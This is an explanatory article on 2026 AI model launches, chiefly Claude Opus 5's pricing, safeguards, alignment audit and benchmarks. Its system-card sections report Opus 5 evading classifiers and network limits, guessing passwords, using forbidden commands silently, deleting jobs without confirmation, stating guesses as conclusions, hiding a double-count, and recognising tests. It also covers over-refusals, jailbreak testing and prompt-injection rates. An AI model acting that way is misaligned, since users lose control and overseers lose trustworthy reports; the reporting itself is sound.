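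Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell that day by as much as 3.2% according to Ifeng, and by as much as 4.43% according to *突发叫停！Gemini 3.5 Pro难产，谷歌跌入失望陷阱*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Both figures are lows during trading, so they may differ only because the writers checked at different times. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 the same day, which makes it harder to know how much of the fall was due to Bloomberg's report.

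### What Google released instead

On 21 July Google released three models from the cheaper end of its range. Gemini 3.6 Flash cost less than 3.5 Flash and was less wordy, which addressed the complaint about tokens. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was for high-volume automated work, and 3.5 Flash Cyber was for security. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) suggested that the biggest news of the day was the Gemini 4 teaser. Google had still not released Gemini 3.5 Pro, the flagship of its current generation.

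In its release notes for the Gemini API, Google (2026) gives these dates for its main general-purpose models:

| Date in 2026 | Model |
|---|---|
| 19 February | Gemini 3.1 Pro (preview) |
| 19 May | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
| 21 July | Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite |
| 13 August | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
| 2 September | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon |

### The launches that never happened

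Several websites nevertheless reported that Google had launched Gemini 3.5 Pro, some on 12 June and others on 17 July. Both reports are wrong.

Google's release notes have no entry for either date and no entry for 3.5 Pro on any date up to 13 October. The notes alone aren't quite conclusive, because they cover only the API and also omit 3.5 Flash Cyber. But Google also publishes monthly round-ups of its AI news, which include consumer products. *The latest AI news we announced in June 2026* (2026) covers a smart speaker and a museum of AI art, and *The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026) covers a reconstruction of a lost Pelé goal. Neither mentions 3.5 Pro, although Google would almost certainly have included the release of its flagship model.

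Google's statement to Bloomberg rules out the June date, since the company was still testing the model on 16 July. The July date seems to have come from a rumour, which some sites probably reported as fact. According to 华尔街见闻, people on social media had been predicting that a model code-named Cappuccino would launch on 17 July, accept two million tokens of input and get better test results than Sol and Fable 5. On 20 July eWeek's *Google Promised Gemini 3.5 Pro by June, but It’s Still Not Here* (2026) reported that Google had missed its own deadline and hadn't set a new one.

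A few members of the public may have used the model briefly. In July, one user posted screenshots of 3.5 Pro on Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. The user had managed only one test and said the model disappeared after 30 minutes.

### From 3.5 Pro to Gemini 4

On 5 August Google reorganised DeepMind, its main AI laboratory. Demis Hassabis gave up the day-to-day running of the lab, and its technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took charge of Gemini and began reporting directly to Pichai. According to The Next Web's *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4*, both of Gemini's technical co-leads, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left for a new company the same day. They may have had reasons unrelated to 3.5 Pro.

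Less than a week later, the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and would promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap, Ifeng reported in *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026). SemiAnalysis also noted that Google ranked only eighth among AI labs on the Intelligence Index. When Gemini 3.7 Flash came out on 13 August, Axios noted in *Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model* (2026) that the promised Pro model still hadn't arrived.

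The best explanation for the delay came in September. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google had discarded candidates for 3.5 Pro because they didn't improve enough on Flash. Computing power was scarce, and Flash models needed less of it to modify than Pro models did, so several research teams could try different ideas on Flash at once. Each new Flash model raised the standard that a Pro model had to beat. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Opus 5 both passed about 74% of their runs on DeepSWE, a coding test, but Flash cost $2.36 a task and Opus 5 cost $11.84, so a more expensive Google model that coded only slightly better than Flash would have had few buyers.

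Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" on 3 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a different flagship in *Gemini 4 Argon* on 30 September, and Google made it generally available on 13 October. The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) states that the launch followed the "cancellation" of 3.5 Pro. That is a fair description of the outcome, though Google never mentioned 3.5 Pro in its release notes, even to withdraw it. It is unclear whether Argon reused any of the work on 3.5 Pro.

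Argon can write up to a million tokens in one answer, compared with 64,000 for earlier Gemini models. According to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a summary on the site News Room America, Google set the price at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens until 30 November, and double that afterwards. Even the full price is a fifth lower than Opus 5's. Google also reported that its engineers submitted over 35% more agent-written code with Argon and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes. These are Google's own figures, but they concern the weakness that had delayed 3.5 Pro.

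Google has since sold Argon alongside other Gemini 4 models called Hydrogen, Carbon and Neon. The blogger Simon Willison found the series' pricing confusing and thought Neon had made it worse.

### Kimi K3

While waiting for Gemini 3.5 Pro, some Google customers compared Gemini with Chinese models. In a thread on Google's developer forum called *Where is Gemini 3.5 pro?*, one user suggested that the company could host Kimi K3 if it couldn't produce a decent Pro model itself.

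Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July in its chatbot and through its API. It promised to release the model's weights, the trained parameters, for anyone to download about ten days later. The weights were not yet available when Opus 5 came out on 24 July, so nobody outside Moonshot could run the model themselves.

K3 is one of the largest open-weight models ever made, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Its mixture-of-experts design divides much of the model into many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 896 experts, of which the model selects 16 for each token. Only 104 billion parameters, under 4% of the total, are active at any moment. This reduces the computing needed for each token, but whoever runs the model must still hold all of it in memory. The weights take up roughly 1.4 terabytes even in the compressed form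 that Moonshot uses, so in practice running K3 requires a rack of data-centre hardware.

K3 ranked fourth on the Intelligence Index when Opus 5 launched, within three points of Fable 5. In Arena's blind comparisons of front-end code, which produces the visible part of a website, K3 beat every leading American model, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* gives K3's rating as 1,678 and Fable 5's as 1,634. On the usual reading of such ratings, developers would prefer K3's work about 56% of the time, a modest lead.

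Axios described K3 as a possible rival to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The title *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) refers to January 2025, when a cheap model from DeepSeek, another Chinese lab, sent American technology shares down sharply. Three days after K3's launch, Alibaba, a Moonshot investor, previewed its own 2.4-trillion-parameter model and promised to release those weights too. A nearly equal model that other firms could host at their own price was awkward news for Anthropic, which was about to ask investors to pay for its future revenue.

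Mowshowitz was less impressed in *On Kimi K3*. He found that the model was slow and used a lot of tokens, and he thought its benchmark results overstated its practical ability. After correcting for that, he considered it roughly what he would have expected from a Moonshot model of this size.

### The distillation charge

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 by distilling Fable 5. Distilling a model means training another model on its answers, which passes on some of its ability without the cost of developing it. Park (2026), in *White House Alleges Moonshot AI Conducted ‘Covert Industrial Distillation’ of Anthropic’s Fable*, also reports an accusation that Moonshot got around US export controls by using servers in Thailand. The servers were GB300s, which contain some of Nvidia's most powerful AI chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent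 threatened sanctions.

Experts objected that the dates didn't fit. Braden Hancock, a researcher at the Laude Institute, said that Fable 5 had been public for only a few weeks, too little time to collect its answers, train a model on them and release that model (*Claude Debuts Another Opus*). The June shutdown of Fable 5 strengthens the objection, because it left Moonshot only about 18 days of public access before K3 launched.

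That is far too short a time to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from another model's answers, but the answers could have played a smaller role. Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, which takes months, and then refine it on a much smaller set of examples. Moonshot could have added answers from Fable 5 at the second stage, and it could have been collecting answers from older Claude models for far longer.

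Mowshowitz roughly agrees. He thinks distillation from Claude, probably mostly from Fable, was clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story". He points to an unofficial early estimate that puts K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If distilling Fable 5 had given Moonshot most of K3's ability, K3 should have scored well above that trend. Moonshot also had two earlier Kimi models that each led the open-weight field on the Intelligence Index before Fable 5 existed.

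If the accusation about the servers is true, it also weakens the one about distillation, because a lab with that much computing power has less need to copy. Anthropic's records of who used Fable 5, and how heavily, would be better evidence than the timing or the benchmark results.

Moonshot hadn't responded when Park's article appeared, four days before the weights were due to be released. The Treasury could use sanctions to make it risky for American companies to deal with Moonshot, but it couldn't recall the model once people around the world had downloaded it.

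## 24 July 2026: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on Friday 24 July 2026, fifteen days after GPT-5.6 went on general release. By Fortune's count, Opus 5 was Anthropic's fourth model in less than two months, after Mythos 5, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5 in June. It replaced Opus 4.8, which was only eight weeks old; Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model is dated 28 May.

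Anthropic advertised Opus 5 as a model for everyday use, nearly as intelligent as Fable 5 at half the price. It also came without most of the conditions that had annoyed Fable 5's customers, and for many customers that probably mattered as much as the test results.

### The complaints about Fable 5

Businesses and developers complained about the cost of Fable 5, which was $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Quartz (2026) called that a significant reduction from the $25 and $125 that Anthropic charged for Mythos Preview, the restricted model it had announced in April. But it was still twice the price of Opus 4.8, and Fable 5 also used a lot of tokens. According to Fortune, customers exhausted their token budgets or ran up large bills. If a model costs twice as much per token and uses 50% more tokens, the job costs three times as much.

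Users began complaining about refusals almost immediately. Gizmodo described some of the refused requests as comically harmless, including questions fit for a third-grader's biology homework. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions at launch because waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model by weeks or months, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026).

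Anthropic's early data showed that Fable 5 handled more than 95% of sessions without help from another model. Programmers who never mentioned viruses raised that average, but a biologist who studied viruses could hardly use Fable 5 for work.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported a separate complaint the day after the launch. AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". With a visible fallback, customers at least know that a weaker model has answered, but with a hidden limit they pay for Fable 5 and can't tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or from the restriction.

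Most subscribers could use Fable 5 only briefly without paying extra. Anthropic had planned to include it in the Pro, Max, Team and some Enterprise plans until 22 June and then charge for usage. The government's order ended that arrangement after three days, and a second free period ended on 7 July. By the time Opus 5 appeared, even customers who paid $200 a month for Claude Max needed usage credits to use Fable 5, Anthropic's best public model.

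Anthropic also kept all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, and customers couldn't opt out, according to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*. It wanted the records to defend against misuse and cyberattacks. For a company that handles medical or legal files, a supplier's copy is itself a risk, and Forrester warned that safety monitoring now came close to potential government visibility. Anthropic later relented. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a new system that promised customers the same privacy as if Anthropic kept no data.

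All this gave Anthropic a good commercial reason to release a cheaper and less restricted model in July, whether or not it was planning to sell shares.

### Price, speed and place in the plans

| | Fable 5 in late July | Opus 5 at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Input, per million tokens | $10 | $5 |
| Output, per million tokens | $50 | $25 |
| Subscriptions | Usage credits | Default on Max, strongest model on Pro |
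| Biology questions | Almost all go to another model | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's |
| Finding flaws in source code | Often blocked | Allowed |
| Data retention | 30 days, compulsory | No requirement for general access |
| Training data ends | January 2026 | May 2026 |

Anthropic priced Opus 5 the same as Opus 4.8. At list prices, a job that reads 200,000 tokens and writes 20,000 costs $1.50 on Opus 5, $1.60 on OpenAI's Sol and $3 on Fable 5.

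Fast mode runs at about 2.5 times the normal speed for twice the price. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives the normal speed as 52.8 tokens per second, so a 20,000-token answer, including reasoning, takes a little over six minutes at normal speed and about two and a half in fast mode. Fast mode costs $10 and $50 per million tokens, the same as Fable 5 at its normal speed. Customers who can wait for results can submit work in batches at half the normal price.

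Opus 5 has a context window of a million tokens, so it can take into account that much text at once, and it can write up to 128,000 tokens in one answer. Filling the window once costs $5, so an agent that sends the same full window twenty times would run up $100 in input charges. With caching, Anthropic charges $10 per million tokens to store input for an hour and 50 cents per million each time the model rereads it, which would reduce the charge for the same twenty requests to $19.50.

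One of the beta features Anthropic released with the model protects this saving by letting developers change Claude's available tools mid-conversation without invalidating the stored text.

A higher setting on Opus 5's five-level effort scale doesn't always help. Some customers who tried Opus 5 before the launch found that it overthought problems and did worse at higher settings, and Anthropic's staff saw it recheck answers. According to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, Anthropic advises developers who reuse prompts written for older models to delete any instructions to verify work, because Opus 5 already does this and the instructions make it check too much.

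This thoroughness can produce impressive results. In the Frontier-Bench task about the machine part, the testers gave Opus 5 no direct way to view the drawing. It wrote an image-processing program to extract the shapes from the raw pixels, then built the part. According to Anthropic, no competing model with the same set-up managed this in five attempts.

Anthropic still recommended Fable 5 for the most advanced projects, such as those where a model works alone for days. DeepLearning.AI also considered Fable 5 better at recalling facts and less likely to make them up.

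### From probe to fallback

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 describes a cybersecurity check that begins with a probe, a simple detector that examines the model's activations for signs of a dangerous request. Activations are large sets of numbers that the model produces as it processes text, and they represent what it is working on. Because the model has to produce them anyway, a probe can screen all traffic with little extra computation.

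When the probe flags an exchange, a second language model, which Anthropic trained as a safety classifier, checks both what the user sent and what Opus 5 wrote. The system uses the combined results from the probe and the classifier to determine whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of forbidden exchanges, then on new attacks from its own automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agent jobs because a jailbreak that works there can enable widespread abuse.

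A blocked cyber request goes to Opus 4.8. In Claude's own apps this happens automatically, and the user sees a notice and a label naming the model that answered. Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so it may also refuse.

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes some awkward effects of this arrangement. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so a document can trigger a fallback even when the user has typed nothing suspicious. The conversation then stays on Opus 4.8 until the user switches back, and the original message may set off the classifier again. Users can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged conversation pauses instead.

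Developers who use the API have to turn on fallback themselves, although Fortune described it as automatic there. Without it, their software receives a response with a code indicating why the model stopped. If a company builds an agent on Opus 5 and forgets to turn on fallback, the agent could stop in the middle of a job.

Anthropic's system blocks requests for Opus 5 to repeat its private reasoning word for word, rather than using fallback. The block guards against distillation, which the White House had accused Moonshot of two days earlier.

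### Cybersecurity requests

Anthropic had published its categories for cybersecurity requests when it brought back Fable 5. The company prohibits uses that help attackers far more than defenders, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power station. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits and penetration testing, in which a professional attacks a client's system with permission that a model usually can't verify. Low-risk dual use includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. Anthropic classes debugging, installing patches and analysing logs as benign.

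On Fable 5, Anthropic treated finding flaws that other widely available models would miss as high-risk. It lets anyone use Opus 5 to look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The classifiers still block penetration testing, exploit writing and searches for flaws in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship their products. Anthropic reasons that a company's own programmers have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary.

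Based on its own testing, Anthropic expected the new classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. Permitting searches for bugs in source code removes many interventions because such searches are a routine part of programming. Anthropic also reduced false alarms on other defensive work, such as fixing known flaws and responding to a break-in. The classifiers caught nearly as much of the harmful material in Anthropic's tests as Fable 5's did, so most of the reduction should come from harmless or defensive requests. Professional penetration testers would notice little of the reduction.

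These professionals can apply to the Cyber Verification Program, which lifts some restrictions for approved users. Organisations already in the programme got a less restricted version of Opus 5 on launch day.

The launch announcement compares these safeguards with those of Opus 4.8, which has weaker restrictions on offensive work. The system card compares them with those of Fable 5, which blocks customers far more often.

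The line between source code and binaries leaves a gap, because attackers can read open-source software as easily as its defenders can. In Anthropic's tests on more than 200 open-source projects, with the safeguards off, Opus 5 found flaws about as successfully as Mythos 5. A $20 subscriber could therefore search such code almost as well as someone using Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to selected partners.

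Anthropic responds that defenders gain more than attackers from knowing where the flaws are, and that exploit writing remains off limits. It adds that Opus 5 is far worse than Mythos 5 at turning flaws into working attacks, partly because Anthropic avoided training it on cyber tasks. Mowshowitz largely accepted this account. But an attacker who finds a simple flaw with Opus 5 can use another model to write the exploit, since even the small Haiku 4.5 wrote one in Anthropic's June tests. The gap between finding and exploiting a flaw offers more protection when the flaw is difficult, since few models can exploit it.

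UK AISI, the British institute that had tested GPT-5.6, rated Opus 5 much closer to Mythos 5. It tested early versions on simulated company networks and judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, weakly defended ones from the inside. Opus 5 completed one such attack in eight of ten attempts. These simulations contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, which an intruder can often exploit without inventing much. Anthropic's tests required new exploits against browsers and other well-studied software, so Opus 5's weakness on them is little evidence of how it would do against a badly run office network.

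Outside testers also attacked the safeguards. Trajectory Labs spent about 100 hours on them and completed one forbidden task, with a method that Anthropic doesn't expect to work widely. 10a Labs spent around 16 hours without success, and an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan made 150 attempts at each task and failed every time. Nobody found a universal jailbreak. UK AISI had found several for GPT-5.6, but Anthropic doesn't report that the institute attacked Opus 5's safeguards.

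Opus 5 also resisted prompt injection better than its predecessor. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email telling it to forward private files. In Anthropic's tests, an attacker with fifteen tries succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. This matters to businesses because a single malicious email could be enough to misdirect an agent with access to company email.

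### Biology

Opus 5 didn't fall back when asked about biology, chemistry or the life sciences. Its protections were similar to those of Opus 4.8 and still blocked the most dangerous material. Anthropic could therefore call Opus 5 its most capable generally available model for scientific research, even though Fable 5 was the stronger underlying model. For customers who wanted help with biology, Opus 5 was more useful than Fable 5 at half the price.

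From launch day, Fable 5 also passed its blocked biology questions to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. On 7 August Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier and reported about 85% fewer biology fallbacks. This result is separate from the forecast for Opus 5's cyber classifiers, which was also about 85%. Fable 5 still passed on professional questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design.

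The case for looser rules on Opus 5 is weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Anthropic treats Opus 5 as a model that could help people with basic technical training produce known weapons, but not as one that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new ones. Yet on Anthropic's automated biology tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5, and slightly better on some. Anthropic ran no trials with human participants because it had concluded that Opus 5 didn't go beyond Mythos 5.

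Anthropic based that conclusion partly on a small protein design experiment. It gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a near-identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs, ranked and checked. Anthropic ran an early version of Opus 5 twice. One run gave up on telling the two proteins apart and produced 17 unranked designs. The other produced no designs and stopped giving any output for the final eight hours. Opus 5 had got stuck running elaborate checks on its own work.

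The failure is striking, but Anthropic compared only one run of Mythos 5 with two of an unfinished Opus 5, and acknowledges that it hasn't repeated the experiment at scale. The weakness may also be easier to fix than a lack of knowledge, since Anthropic tells developers that the wrong instructions make the model check too much. With better instructions, a user might get better results in biology from Opus 5 than Anthropic did.

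### How the behavioural audit works

Anthropic called Opus 5 its "most aligned model to date". Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches the values and goals its developer intended. Anthropic based the claim mainly on an automated behavioural audit, in which AI models test another model.

Anthropic began with about 1,600 descriptions of situations, most written by hand. They include attempts at misuse, chances for the model to misbehave unprompted, and ordinary work. An investigator model acts out each situation with the model under test. It can play the user, write the developer's instructions, invent tool results, and go back to try another approach. It can also write harmful replies in the tested model's name to see whether that model continues in the same way.

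Anthropic also gave the models real tools on isolated computers, some of which held copies of the company's own code. It based 163 of the situations on real sessions in which a model would have had a good opportunity to undermine the company's safety work. Anthropic ran two investigations from each description, about 3,200 in all. A separate judge model, Mythos 5, scored Opus 5's behaviour on several dozen qualities, including deception and recklessness.

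Opus 5 scored better overall than Sonnet 5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. It cooperated with misuse less than any other model in the comparison, deceived users less, and took fewer reckless actions. It also adhered more closely to Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have.

Anthropic warns that the audit's scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms because they depend on which situations it chose. "Most aligned to date" therefore means that Opus 5 scored better than earlier Claude models on this test, and customers can't infer from it how often the model will misbehave. The judge was also a Claude model, so it may share some of Opus 5's blind spots.

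Opus 5 did less well on another test in the same system card. When Anthropic sent the models plainly harmful requests through the API, with no surrounding conversation, Opus 5 gave a harmless response 96.3% of the time, compared with 97.5% for Opus 4.8. The other recent Claude models also did slightly better than Opus 5. Most of the difference came from answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that contained too much practical detail. Opus 5 may well be harder to trick over a long conversation but still a little too willing to give harmful detail when asked directly.

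The safeguards made the audit scores slightly worse because Opus 4.8, which is less aligned, takes over when a classifier blocks a request. Anthropic argues that the combination is still safer because Opus 4.8 can do less harm. That is plausible for cyberattacks, where ability matters most, but it also shows that an alignment score is a poor measure of danger.

UK AISI provided some independent support. It had Opus 5 work as an AI safety researcher and never saw it sabotage the research unprompted. It then placed the model in the middle of sessions where sabotage had already begun. Opus 5 actively continued the sabotage in 2 of 1,482 cases, or 0.1%, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.8 and 13.6% for Mythos 5.

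However, when UK AISI asked Opus 5 to tell a test session from a real one, it chose correctly 95% of the time, better than any earlier model. It rarely mentioned unprompted that it was in a test, but a model can notice a test without saying so. The institute therefore couldn't be confident that Opus 5 would behave as well in real use as it had in tests.

### The problems in the system card

Anthropic's most common concern was false confidence. It used automated tools to summarise about one and a half million episodes from the last phase of training, and found a surprising number in which Opus 5 presented a guess as a conclusion. In one episode, about a cube-folding puzzle, the model privately chose B because that seemed the typical answer to such puzzles. It then gave the user a geometric explanation, though it had never done the analysis.

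Early users also reported unsupported claims, sometimes based on invented data, followed by theatrical retractions. On a test of factual knowledge, Opus 5 gave more correct answers than Opus 4.8 but also more false ones, because it declined fewer questions. For a company that wants a model to work unsupervised for a day, a confident wrong answer is worse than an admission of ignorance because nobody knows to check it.

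Opus 5 also sometimes got around restrictions to finish a job. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught attempts to evade safety classifiers or network limits in fewer than one in 10,000 responses, about the same rate as for Mythos 5. An early version accidentally lost its login to a service and tried to get back in by guessing common passwords. A nearly finished version used a forbidden command to open a website without telling the user, after reasoning that the rule couldn't have meant what it seemed to mean.

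In one audit session, the instructions required fresh confirmation from the user before any deletion. Opus 5 decided that an earlier request to clean up the batch counted as confirmation, and deleted 120 jobs. Anthropic saw no sign that the model was pursuing goals of its own in any of this. The persistence looks much like what helped Opus 5 read a drawing it couldn't view, and it will be hard to train away without losing some of that ability.

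Some problems did not appear in the model's written reasoning. Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that translates a model's activations into short English descriptions. In one task, an early version of Opus 5 was checking expenses and noticed that it was about to count a receipt twice. It wrote that it would mention the overlap. The tool's description of its activations at that moment included the idea that a grader probably wouldn't care, although nobody had mentioned a grader. The model then reported the double-counted total without mentioning the overlap.

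A model produced these translations, and they could be wrong. If they are roughly right, they weaken one of the audit's more encouraging results. Opus 5 wrote about being in a test less often than other recent Claude models, but it may have thought about it without writing it down.

Anthropic also had Mythos 5 compare a draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 found the draft honest, but said it didn't cover how Opus 5 behaves when directing other agents, including that it sometimes passed on their claims without verifying them. It also said the draft understated how often Opus 5 made confident claims and later retracted them. Anthropic called the review broadly reasonable and revised the section. A review by another of the company's own models is weak assurance, but this one exposed two faults that customers running teams of agents would want to know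 about.

When Anthropic released Opus 5, it rated the risk that misaligned behaviour by its models could contribute to a catastrophe as very low. It raised the rating to low in a risk report the following month, citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests.

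## How Opus 5 compared with GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 in tests and cost

Opus 5 entered the Intelligence Index in first place, but its lead was so small that the leading models differed more in cost than in ability. Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) lists scores of 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, all at max effort.

Artificial Analysis calls Opus 5 and Fable 5 "effectively tied", so the one-point gap between them is best treated as within the margin of error. The two-point gap between Opus 5 and Sol is only slightly more reliable. On 6 August Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the AI models that grade some of the answers and updated one of the nine tests. Opus 5 rose to 63, and Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* gives Sol's score on the revised index as 61. The gap was still two points, but the revision had moved each score by as much as the distance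 between first and third place. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol* provides better evidence of a lead over Sol. It uses a later and harder version of the index, on which Opus 5 scored 51 and Sol 47.

Which of the three models was best in July depends on whose average is used, since the research institute Epoch AI ranked them in a different order. Sol came first on Epoch's Capabilities Index, while Fable 5 scored 161 and Opus 5 scored 159, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. Opus 5 and Fable 5 tied behind Sol on Epoch's software engineering index.

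Opus 5 at xhigh effort and Sol at max effort tied for first place on the Coding Agent Index with 67 points, each running in its own company's coding tool. Sol had scored 80 on it two weeks earlier, so Artificial Analysis presumably changed the tests or the scoring, and the two figures can't be compared.

### From list price to the bill

If a job took 200,000 input tokens and 40,000 output tokens on each model, Opus 5 would cost $2.00 at list prices, split evenly between input and output. Sol would cost $2.20 because its output price is 20% higher, and Fable 5 would cost $4.00 because its input and output prices are both double those of Opus 5.

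| | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same job at list price | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.20 |
| Average cost per Intelligence Index task | $2.03 | $2.75 | $1.54 |
| Intelligence Index | 61 | 60 | 59 |

At list price, Opus 5 is 9% cheaper than Sol and half the price of Fable 5. On the index, it cost 32% more per task than Sol and 26% less than Fable 5. The per-task differences don't match the list-price differences because the models used different numbers of tokens.

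Fable 5's rates are exactly double those of Opus 5 for input, output and cached text. Fable 5's average task cost $2.75, so the same tokens would have cost about $1.38 at Opus 5's rates. Opus 5's average task cost $2.03, so it used roughly 48% more tokens. The true figure may be a little lower, because the cheaper Opus 4.8 probably answered some of Fable 5's requests.

Sol has the same input and cache rates as Opus 5 but costs $30 per million output tokens instead of $25. The tokens that cost $1.54 on Sol would have cost between $1.28 on Opus 5, if they were all output, and $1.54, if they were all input. Opus 5 therefore used between 32% and 58% more tokens than Sol, assuming that caching cut both models' costs by about the same share.

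Much of that volume is text the model reads repeatedly. In Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost* (2026), Sol wrote about 15,000 tokens per task, which cost only 45 cents at its output rate. Most of the remaining cost was for input, largely earlier text sent to the model again. If each turn adds about the same amount of text, doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total text the model reads. On AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis (2026) counted an average of 103 turns per task for Opus 5 at max effort, compared with 55 for Opus 4.8.

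The result was very different on CursorBench, where Opus 5 scored 70% at $8.23 per task and Fable 5 scored 70.5% at $17.32, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. At half the price, the same number of tokens would have cost $8.66, so Opus 5 used about 5% fewer tokens than Fable 5. The same calculation for AA-Briefcase suggests that Opus 5 used about 60% more. "Half the price of Fable 5" was therefore about right for programmers using Cursor, but it overstated the saving for someone who wanted a large set of business files turned into a report.

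These costs can change after a test is over, because Artificial Analysis calculates them from token counts and live measurements of how often a model's cache is working. That may be why its figure for Sol rose from $1.04 per task on 9 July to $1.54 by the time Opus 5 came out, even though OpenAI had not changed its prices. By 1 September Artificial Analysis (2026) had also raised its figures for Opus 5 to $2.34 and Fable 5 to $3.14. Opus 5 was still 25% cheaper than Fable 5, so that discount seems reliable, but how much more Opus 5 costs than Sol is much less certain.

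On the harder version of the index, Opus 5 at max effort cost nearly three times as much per task as Sol.

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Output tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, max | 51 | $5.86 | 73,000 |
| Opus 5, xhigh | 50 | $4.88 | 61,000 |
| Opus 5, high | 48 | $3.61 | 46,000 |
| Sol, max | 47 | $1.99 | 29,000 |
| Opus 5, medium | 45 | $2.19 | 29,000 |
| Sol, xhigh | 44 | $1.18 | 20,000 |
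| Sol, high | 42 | $0.81 | 13,000 |
| Opus 5, low | 39 | $1.10 | 15,000 |
| Sol, medium | 39 | $0.50 | 8,000 |
| Sol, low | 33 | $0.26 | 4,000 |

By then, OpenAI had cut Sol's price to $4 and $20 per million tokens. At July's prices, Sol's $1.99 would have been between $2.50 and $3, so Opus 5 would still have cost about twice as much.

Opus 5 at medium effort and Sol at max effort both wrote about 29,000 tokens per task, with similar costs and scores. A customer satisfied with a score of 47 or lower would have saved money with Sol. Only Opus 5 scored above 47, and raising its effort from high to max added three points to its score and $2.25 to the cost per task.

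### When more effort makes the code worse

For programming, max effort on Opus 5 was often a waste of money. The testing company Vals AI ran the model at all five effort settings on Vibe Code Bench. Its score rose from 76.7% at low to 89.8% at high, then slipped to 88.3% at xhigh and 88.4% at max. That drop is small enough to be noise, but the top two settings cost more than high. Vals AI also found that they tended to produce more complicated programs with more errors.

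FrontierCode, a test from the AI coding company Cognition, showed a similar pattern. It has 150 tasks based on real changes to open-source software and grades whether a maintainer could accept the model's work as it stands. Opus 5 did best at medium effort. At higher settings it tended to tidy up code it hadn't been asked to change, which lowered its score. Anthropic found that a short instruction to stay within the task recovered most of the lost points, though it reported the scores without that instruction.

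Time limits can also lower scores at higher effort settings. The Decoder reports that the model did better on Terminal-Bench 2.1 at high effort than at max, because at max it spent so long on each attempt that it could fit in fewer of them.

More effort did improve Opus 5's office work, raising its AA-Briefcase rating from 1,606 at high effort to 1,693 at xhigh and 1,720 at max. Programmers had good reason to keep the default setting of high, but an analyst writing an important report might reasonably have paid for more effort.

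### Office work

Opus 5's clearest lead in outside tests was in professional work. GDPval-AA gives models 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a slide deck, and rates them through blind comparisons of their work. Opus 5 scored 1,861, compared with 1,747 for Fable 5 and 1,736 for Sol. Under the usual interpretation of such ratings, the judges would prefer Opus 5's work to either rival's about two times in three.

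AA-Briefcase is closer to a real consulting job. A model gets a business problem that runs over several weeks, with thousands of files, and has to produce the documents a client would expect. AI models judge the documents on their analysis, their presentation and whether they meet a checklist of requirements, and the rating combines all three.

Opus 5 led Fable 5 by 146 points and Sol by 215. At high effort, it still beat Fable 5 and cost $10.41 per task, compared with $22.30 for Fable 5. Opus 5 met 58% of the checklist requirements, Fable 5 met 56% and Sol met 42%.

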